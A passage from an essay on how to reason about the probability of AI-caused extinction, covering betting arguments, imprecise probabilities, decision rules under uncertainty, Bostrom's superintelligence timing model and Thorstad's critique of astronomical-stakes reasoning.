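The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so the bet is about extinction, and he would win even if AI took over but left people alive.

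Yudkowsky's credence is hard to work out from these terms. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar today, after inflation, the bet is a good deal only if he puts the risk above 50%. If he discounts future money at 2% a year, the threshold falls to about 35%. At 5.5% a year, the $200 is worth only $100 today even if he is certain to pay it, so he could accept the bet while thinking AI is perfectly safe. For this reason, Caplan regards the bet mainly as one that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

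The bet is even harder to interpret because a borrower wouldn't have to repay an ordinary bank loan either if the world ended. A person who could borrow $100 at 2% above inflation would owe the bank about $129 in today's money after 13 years, rather than the $200 owed to Caplan, so they should prefer the bank whatever they believe about AI. Yudkowsky also had another motive. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

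*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 in return for $500 after inflation if the world survives until the same date. That doubles Caplan's money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year, so accepting the bet takes much more pessimism (or impatience). Caplan adds that people who took AI doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who is almost certain that the end is near, but a weak one to someone who puts the risk at 20% over ten years. Such a person has reason to discount future money by only about 2.2% a year more than other people do, and still expects an 80% chance of having to repay the debts.

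### What coherence leaves open

Suppose one person gives extinction a 1% chance and survival 99%, and another gives extinction 90% and survival 10%. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, so a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from either person, and the argument from sure loss gives neither a reason to move towards the other's probabilities.

De Finetti accepted that two people could reasonably hold different probabilities, and he denied that there was an objective probability for them to discover. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, stresses that de Finetti didn't think "anything goes". According to Dawid, a person's description of the world should take full account of what they know and aim to be a good description. This is sensible advice, but it requires much more than avoiding a sure loss, and it doesn't determine how much a given piece of evidence about AI should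 change anyone's mind.

Coherence is more useful when a person states several probabilities. In Hickman's example, one person's figures for a cyberattack implied a higher risk of catastrophe than the one in a million they had stated. The person can use the rules of probability to find which figures conflict, but not to determine which one has to change.

The argument developed from Ramsey to Savage therefore rebuts the claim that a unique event cannot have a probability. It does much less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask why people burdened by a policy should accept an official's probability. An official can coherently assign a probability of 90% without having any reason that would persuade the public.

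### Probabilities for unique events

Much of the popular defence of these numbers is more practical. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* mentions the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon gave him a 70% chance of survival. No surgeon had done the operation before, so the figure made no sense as a frequency, but most patients would want to hear such a judgment.

The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities for unique events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Like Hickman, he thinks numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which fits both a landing on Pluto by 2050 and a landing in the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is far less likely. A space agency might plan quite differently for Mars if the chance of a landing by 2050 were 25% instead of 5%.

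Critics often complain that a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. A person would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin they suspect is biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has secretly sorted into two groups labelled "heads" and "tails". The probability is the same even though they know far more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the number can ask the speaker.

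He also points to the forecasting team Samotsvety, which might put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%. If events the team rates at 17% happen about 17% of the time, an oil trader would do better using that number than 38%. Critics who still don't want to call it a probability can say "shmrobability", he suggests, and use it in the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%. The oil trader has good reason to trust Samotsvety's number because the team has a track record on similar questions, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

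Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than probabilities about impeachment. But he argues that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that most people find this absurd because they do know something. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low number, but also that AI is more dangerous than some other technologies, which suggests a higher one. Their probability is the number they reach after weighing such facts.

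The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* calls the claim about 50% "insane". There is good reason to doubt the claim. In the example of the unknown process, "heads" and "tails" are interchangeable because the labels are secret and arbitrary, but "AI destroys the world" and "AI does not destroy the world" aren't. If someone divided the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment and survival with humans in control, the same reasoning would give each a third, and extinction would fall from 50% to 33% without any new evidence. Ignorance alone therefore supplies no neutral starting point, though this doesn't undermine Alexander's advice to state a number after weighing what one knows.

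The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, is not very worried about extinction, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He is more concerned about an incident that kills 1% of the population or more. But he rejects the argument that people can ignore the danger because nobody knows how to estimate it. AI won't do less harm just because forecasters are bad at predicting it. People take precautions against a catastrophe from synthetic biology even though nobody can give a precise probability for one.

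This is a good reply to anyone who treats a lack of estimates as evidence of safety. But a lack of estimates isn't evidence of danger either, since a harmless technology can be just as hard to forecast. Marcus also separates the probability of a disaster from what people know about it, while for de Finetti a probability was only a person's judgment based on what they know. A follower of de Finetti could accept Marcus's conclusion but would restate it as the claim that people who know little about AI should not give disaster a probability close to zero.

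Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, who also criticised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, to explain why a rough number is worth having. Englander says that people with a higher P(doom) are willing to sacrifice more to reduce the risk. In a comment on Marcus's essay, he recommends first working out which values of P(doom) would change a decision, because a better estimate is useful only if it could change one.

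### Allowing for a flawed argument

Someone who states a probability may also doubt the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that doubt in the probability itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A scientific report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

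P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. The reader also thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

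A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because two pieces of software used different units.

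The formula can also lower an estimate. Suppose that an argument gives AI extinction a probability of 99%, has a 20% chance of being flawed, and would leave a risk of 10% if it were. The overall probability is

(0.99 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.2) ≈ 81%

Doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what it would be without that argument. An estimate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move except away from that extreme.

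For an estimate in the middle, it is less clear whether the correction should raise or lower it. Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters there and might change 10% to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is very unlikely to be flawed, but few arguments about AI are that secure. If an argument gives a 10% risk and has a 30% chance of being flawed, the overall probability could be anything from 7% to 37%, depending on the risk if the argument is flawed.

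This leads to the main objection, which is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same complaint about model error. In the example of the report, the guess determines nearly the whole answer:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

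Ord and colleagues agree that this number is the hardest to estimate, but they show that sometimes it is enough to know how small the number must be for the risk to be acceptable. Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

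Finding a flaw also does not always mean that the danger is greater. Physicists had estimated that an earlier collider in New York had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of turning the Earth into "strange matter". Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival, which every living observer would see however dangerous such collisions were. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

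Ord and colleagues also answer the objection by recommending independent arguments. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Suppose that either argument, if sound, limits the risk to one in a billion, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if both failed. The overall risk is then about two in a billion. Independent arguments can therefore make the unknown part of the risk too small to matter, although they never eliminate it.

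A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones could not lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to cause a disaster, and that even stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster could happen only if all three arguments failed.

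The calculation depends heavily on the two arguments failing independently. If one flaw in every ten is a shared mistake that ruins both, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000, and the overall risk rises from two in a billion to about one in 10 million. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, gives reasons to worry about shared mistakes in the collider case. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole, but two years later two teams showed that the new one might. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, then relied on the argument that any black hole would evaporate, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. The people who did the main safety assessments worked for CERN or had ties to it.

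Independent arguments are harder to find for AI. Two forecasters may reach the same probability with different arguments that rely on the same guess about how soon superintelligence will arrive. If that guess is wrong, both arguments fail.

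## The view that the answer should be a range

Anyone who accepts that an argument about AI extinction risk could be flawed has to guess how large the risk is if the argument fails. A defender of single probabilities would use that guess to arrive at one number. Some economists, philosophers and risk analysts would instead report a range, because they think the evidence isn't precise enough to justify choosing a number within it.

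### Risk, uncertainty and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where they do not. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe Knightian uncertainty as a situation where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. They think advanced AI is harder still, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, John Maynard Keynes also argued in 1921 that people cannot always use judgment to give a probability a numerical value.

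Savage's theory does not allow this distinction, since anyone who follows his axioms has a probability for everything. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged the theory with a simple choice. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whether the prize is for red or for black. No single probability fits both preferences, because together they imply that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

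In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) consider this a common mistake. A good argument for their view is that players who may choose the winning colour can toss a fair coin to decide, which gives them a 50% chance with the unknown urn whatever the mix. But if someone else has fixed the colour, a cautious player can still point out that the chance of winning might be anything from 0% to 100%.

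### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents such a state of mind with a set of probabilities. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of an evaluator who thinks an AI model has between a 25% and a 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. The evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as heads in one toss.

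Someone who cannot choose between Ann, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 72%, and Ben, who put it at 19%, could adopt the whole range from 19% to 72%. When new evidence arrives, that person updates every probability in the set by Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. Evidence 100 times as likely under the optimistic framework as under the pessimistic one would then shift the range to between 1.2% and 4.4%.

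The ends of a range leave out part of what the person believes. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails might each have a probability between 10% and 90%, but the two must add up to 100%. Someone who saw only the ends could wrongly conclude that both might have a 90% chance at the same time.

### What the data leave open

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a way of deriving ranges from incomplete data. Suppose that 80% of the people in a survey answer a question, and half of those say yes. The share of everyone surveyed who would say yes is between 40%, if all the people who didn't answer would have said no, and 60%, if they would all have said yes. Closing this gap requires answers from those people or an assumption about them, and surveying more people at the same response rate would not close it.

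The same reasoning applies to a forecast when evidence for one part of it is missing. Suppose good evidence put the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at 40%, but nobody had any evidence about whether it would cause extinction. If AI could cause extinction only by becoming superintelligent, the probability of extinction from AI by 2040 would lie between 0% and 40%. Better evidence about when superintelligence will arrive could change the upper end of that range but not the lower end.

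Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study missing probability in a more abstract setting, using AIXI, an idealised agent with a universal prior. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all. The agent's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 100%. For example, it might assign 60% to a green light and 30% to a red light, leaving 10% unassigned.

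Theorists have usually interpreted the missing 10% as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and propose treating the missing 10% as ignorance instead. The agent would then consider every way of dividing it between the two lights, which puts the probability of green between 60% and 70%. If green is worth 10 points and red is worth nothing, the expected value is between 6 and 7 points. The calculation they examine uses the lowest value, 6, which is also the result if the missing 10% is death and death is worth nothing. But they caution that ignorance alone does not justify using the lowest value. A forecaster whose scenarios cover only 90% of the possibilities must also choose how to treat the other 10%.

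### Choosing with a range

A range is often enough for a decision. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and cuts by a tenth the risk of losing 1,000 units. If the probability of the loss is P, the measure is worth

0.1 × P × 1,000 = 100 × P

units, so it pays for itself when P is above 1%. If the range is 0.1% to 0.8%, no probability in it favours the measure, and nobody needs to find out which one is right. If the range is 2% to 12%, every probability in it favours the measure.

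A range of 0.1% to 12% includes the threshold, so comparing expected losses does not show which option is better, and people need a further rule. Maxmin expected utility chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest.

| Option | Expected loss if P is 0.1% | Expected loss if P is 12% | Largest regret |
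|---|---|---|---|
| Take the measure | 1.9 | 109 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 120 | 11 |

Both rules favour the measure here. Its worst expected loss is 109 units, compared with 120 for doing nothing, and its largest regret is 0.9 units, compared with 11. The rules disagree if the range is 0.1% to 1.5%. Maxmin still favours the measure because the upper end is above 1%. But doing nothing now has a largest regret of 0.5 units, which is less than the measure's 0.9, so minimax regret favours doing nothing.

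In this example, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range, and maxmin to the same choice as using the upper end. A person who follows either rule therefore chooses as if they had a single probability, at least in this decision.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. With a range of 0.1% to 12%, one may either take the measure or do nothing. Seamus Bradley defended imprecise probabilities in his doctoral thesis and applied them to climate policy. He called his conclusions "largely negative", because decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

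### Does a range imply a single number?

Friedman and Zeckhauser think people who must act immediately gain nothing from a range. Their main example is a series of meetings in 2011 about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Advisers' estimates of the probability ran from 30% or 40% to 95%. President Barack Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about 50%.

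Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that if 40% and 80% are equally plausible, the situation is like drawing a ball from one of two identical-looking urns, one with 40% red balls and the other with 80%. The chance of drawing red is 60%, and anyone who used a different figure would be treating one urn as more likely than the other. Averaging four of the advisers' estimates (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) in the same way gives 69%, well above Obama's figure.

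This is convincing when people can say how plausible each part of the range is, but people who use ranges often say they can't. Taking the midpoint isn't neutral either, because it depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint between 0.1% and 12% is about 6%, while the geometric mean, the midpoint by ratio, is about 1.1%, barely above the threshold for the measure. Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued over a similar choice between averages.

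The difficulty is greatest for rare events. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that if "remote" means anything from 0% to 10%, with no part of the range more plausible than another, the term is equivalent to an estimate of 5%. That estimate would greatly exaggerate the probability of many dangers that intelligence analysts call remote.

### Confidence and the value of waiting

Two people can give the same probability and have good reasons to act differently. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's example, analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%. In one version, they have exhausted their sources, and a month from now the estimate will be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, the coming month brings a 35% chance of proof that he is there, a 15% chance of proof that he is not, and a 50% chance of no change. The average future estimate is 70% in both versions, but waiting is much more useful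 in the second. Friedman and Zeckhauser use the term "responsiveness" for how much an estimate could change with new information.

Responsiveness helps to show the value of better information. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0.1% or 12%, and research could reveal which before anyone had to decide on the measure. Without the research, the measure is the better choice. If the research showed that P was 0.1%, people would skip the measure and avoid wasting 0.9 units. There is a 50% chance of that result, so the research is worth up to 0.45 units. If people would lose more than that by waiting for the answer, they should act before they have it.

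A later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017), separates confidence into responsiveness, the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. Reliability may not change the expected loss, but it can affect whether a policy is justified. For example, in 2007 the CIA was virtually certain that a site in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but it reported this conclusion with low confidence because it could not find the other parts of the programme. President George W. Bush decided not to bomb the site. According to the CIA's director at the time, Bush thought the low confidence made a pre-emptive strike very hard to justify.

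In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this account to AI. They think that extinction forecasts lack reliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary widely. They also write that little evidence could change people's minds about the risk, which would mean the forecasts have low responsiveness. This supports their doubts about the numbers, but it weakens the case for delaying a decision until the numbers improve.

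### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows that an argument can make a lot of progress without settling on a single probability. He asks when to launch superintelligence if the aim is to give people now alive the longest or best lives, using values from 1% to 99% for the risk that it kills everyone.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

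(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. On these assumptions, two people who put the risk at 5% and 30% should make the same choice.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, once research has made the technology safer. Bostrom's results for this version of the choice depend on how much the remaining risk falls each year.

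| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |

If safety research halves the risk every year, the best delay is under five years, however high the initial risk. At slower rates, the best delay depends much more on the initial risk. Choosing a delay therefore requires estimating both the initial risk and how much a delay would reduce it.

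The results also depend on values. If the chance that launch kills everyone stays at 50%, people who value all future years equally should launch at once, but people who discount the future by 3% a year should never launch. Another version of the model also makes life after superintelligence twice as good and gives each added year less value than the one before. In that version, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about eight years, when the risk would still be about 21%.

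In a further version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows for safety tests and treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. These average 50%, so Bostrom here replaces the range with a single starting probability. The tests improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios he considers, because they can show that an earlier launch is safe enough or justify a longer wait.

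*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whose interests could favour a much longer delay. Bostrom acknowledges this. He also acknowledges that a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence could make it worth waiting as long as 50 years. A commenter on the paper complained that almost no reader would realise how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström interprets the paper as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances.

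### Policies that help across the range

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the threshold calculation shows what this requires. Suppose the measure that costs 1 unit also brings 0.95 units of other benefits, such as protection from ordinary cyberattacks. Its net cost is then 0.05 units, so it is worth taking whenever P is above 0.05%, and every value in the range from 0.1% to 12% is above that. If the other benefits are worth more than 1 unit, the measure is worth taking even when P is zero.

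*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. This is sensible if research can narrow the range enough to change a decision, but it assumes that researchers can get useful evidence.

The advice is less helpful for a policy with major drawbacks and few other benefits. For example, a long pause in AI development might be an excellent choice if P is 12% and a very poor one if P is 0.1%.

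### Where the ends come from

One objection is that the ends of a range need as much justification as a single number. Someone who cannot defend a probability of 6% may be equally unable to defend a range of 0.1% to 12%. The ends can also determine the decision. Under maxmin, lowering the upper end from 12% to 0.9% would mean rejecting the measure.

Defenders can reply that a decision rarely requires knowing a range's exact ends. Showing that P is above 1% is enough to justify the measure, and is easier than showing that P is 6%. Wilson and colleagues add that assessors should report whether the knowledge behind a range is strong, moderate or weak, so that readers do not mistake its ends for measurements.

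The upper end is particularly hard to defend if some dangers have not occurred to anyone. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams keep inventing detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The proposal could reveal dangers that a range had left out, but the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgments.

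### Ranges that never narrow

A very wide range can prevent people from learning. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 90% under a pessimistic framework and 1% under an optimistic one, and someone's set includes every degree of confidence in the pessimistic framework short of complete certainty either way. Their range is then 1% to 90%. If they receive evidence that is 100 times as likely under the optimistic framework, a confidence of 99.99% in the pessimistic framework falls only to 99%. The set also includes starting values even closer to certainty, so the range remains 1% to 90% however strong the evidence is.

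Philosophers call this belief inertia. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that it does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. The person who adopted only the range between Ben's and Ann's estimates avoided it, since the same evidence moved that range from 19–72% to 1.2–4.4%. But leaving out the most extreme opinions needs its own justification. It also does not help if the frameworks predict the same evidence, since the range then stays as wide as before.

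### Choices that conflict over time

The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a certain profit. Suppose someone thinks an event has a probability between 10% and 80%. One bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not. A second bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person who follows maxmin and considers each bet separately rejects both, because each has a negative expected value at one end of the range. No single probability would lead a person to reject both, since it would have to be above 60% to reject the first and below 40% to reject the second.

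A government could make the same mistake. It might reject a policy that helps if AI is dangerous, then a year later reject one that helps if AI is safe, even though adopting both would have left the country better off in either case.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends imprecise models against Elga's argument. One possible reply to Elga is that someone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take them together. But that person must then value the second bet differently depending on whether they took the first, even though taking the first provides no evidence about the event. Another reply is that rationality does not require a series of choices to fit together, but this is less helpful to a government whose AI policy will consist of many choices over many years.

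### When waiting is dangerous too

Worst-case rules work best when only one option could end in disaster. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the precautionary principle has helped to justify preventive measures in EU law when the science is uncertain. The principle gives much less guidance if the preventive measure might also lead to a catastrophe.

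Suppose that building superintelligence carries an extinction risk of between 1% and 30%, and that never building it leaves a risk in the same range from wars and pandemics that superintelligence would have prevented. The worst case is 30% for both options, so maxmin gives a tie. If the two risks can vary independently, minimax regret also gives a tie, because either choice could turn out to be 29 percentage points worse than the other. A small change to either upper end would break the tie, so the decision would depend on the numbers people are least sure of.

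Defenders of caution can reply that people can end a pause that proves unnecessary but cannot reverse extinction. This is a good reason to prefer a short delay when the ranges are similar. It is a weaker reason for a long one, because about 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes, and those who die during a pause will not benefit when it ends.

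## Whether the argument needs tiny probabilities or astronomical stakes

Bostrom's calculation about when to launch superintelligence counts only people now alive. In 2013 he had made a very different argument, which counts everyone who might ever live, and which the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average:

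10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

A policy that removed a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people now alive would save 80 million lives on average. Bostrom's 2013 argument reaches nearly the same figure by combining an immense future with a minute change in probability. The argument about people now alive depends on a much larger change in probability, but not on future generations. The worries about Pascal's mugging and infinite values apply mainly to Bostrom's version.

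### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses other risks. Price thinks the editors lacked the expertise to be as certain as that advice requires. Because wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to everyone's death, he places the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss it.

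Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could destroy humanity. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, although the agency's engineers thought the true figure was about 1 in 100.

One objection is that anyone could then block any project by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that this is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny", citing a single survey from 2021. His reply takes for granted the estimates that critics dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would say that a claimed 10% shows only what someone believes, and Pascal's mugger could claim 10% too. Price's better point is that many leading AI researchers are giving the warning. That is a good reason to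 investigate the danger, but a weaker reason to impose burdensome restrictions.

His bar is also less extreme than the objection suggests, as long as the loss is finite. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, removing that risk would be worth $8 billion. That sum would pay for a large research programme but would hardly justify giving up a technology that might be worth trillions.

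### How much future there is to lose

The astronomical version of the argument needs an estimate of what humanity gains by surviving this century. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

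v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survival secures this century's value, v, and the expected value of later centuries, v × (1 − r) / r. Together these come to v / r.
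3. The gain is therefore f × r × v / r = f × v.

The gain does not depend on the risk r, which cancels out. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points and survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.1v. If r is 2%, with f still at 10%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v.

This is a problem for anyone who estimates P(E) and the loss separately and multiplies them. In the simple model, a higher risk shortens the future in exact proportion, so the expected loss from this century's risk is always v. Someone who expects every century to be as dangerous as this one can't combine a high P(doom) with the loss of a billion-year future.

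Pessimism about risk weakens the argument even more if we measure the reduction in percentage points. Cutting the risk by one point is worth 0.05v when it starts at 20% and 0.5v when it starts at 2%. Thorstad also considers the case where centuries grow more valuable over time, which raises the value of reducing risk most when risk is low. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%.

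But 0.1v is still large, equivalent to a billion lives if a century holds 10 billion. The simple model does rule out justifying almost any effort by its tiny effect on the risk, because removing a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth only about a hundredth of one life.

### Whether later centuries will be safer

The gain is far larger if the danger soon passes. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The later centuries are then worth 9,999v, so surviving this one is worth 10,000v. Raising the chance of survival by 2 percentage points therefore gains 200v, which is 2,000 times the gain in the simple model.

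The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils". The gain from reducing risk now depends on how long that period lasts and how safe the following centuries are. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Number of dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
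|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

The size of the loss therefore depends on how safe we assume future centuries will be. Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting them to be safe. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad sees no detailed account of how wisdom would make the risk thousands of times smaller. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could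 presumably reach settlers on Mars.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, which is the most important reason to expect risk to fall in the case of AI. A superintelligence that served human interests could perhaps prevent wars and pandemics from then on. Someone who expects this can consistently believe that the risk is high now and will be very low later. But they still have to explain why such a system would stay safe for thousands of centuries, which is a much stronger claim than that people can survive its arrival.

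A defender of the astronomical argument doesn't have to show that a safe future is likely, though. If someone gives 1% credence to the case worth 200v and 99% to the simple model, their average gain is about 2.1v, and 95% of it comes from the case they consider unlikely. Expected-value reasoning permits this, but the argument then relies on a small probability of an enormous value, even if P(doom) is high. The 1% is also a guess, and if the credence were one in a million, the 200v case would add almost nothing to the average.

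### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad thinks Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a bigger change than it sounds, because it refers to the total risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million. If the risk would otherwise be 20% a century, every century's risk must be about 100,000 times lower. Someone who thinks later centuries will be extremely safe anyway can reply that a tiny cut in this century's risk is enough, so the disagreement is again about how dangerous those centuries will be.

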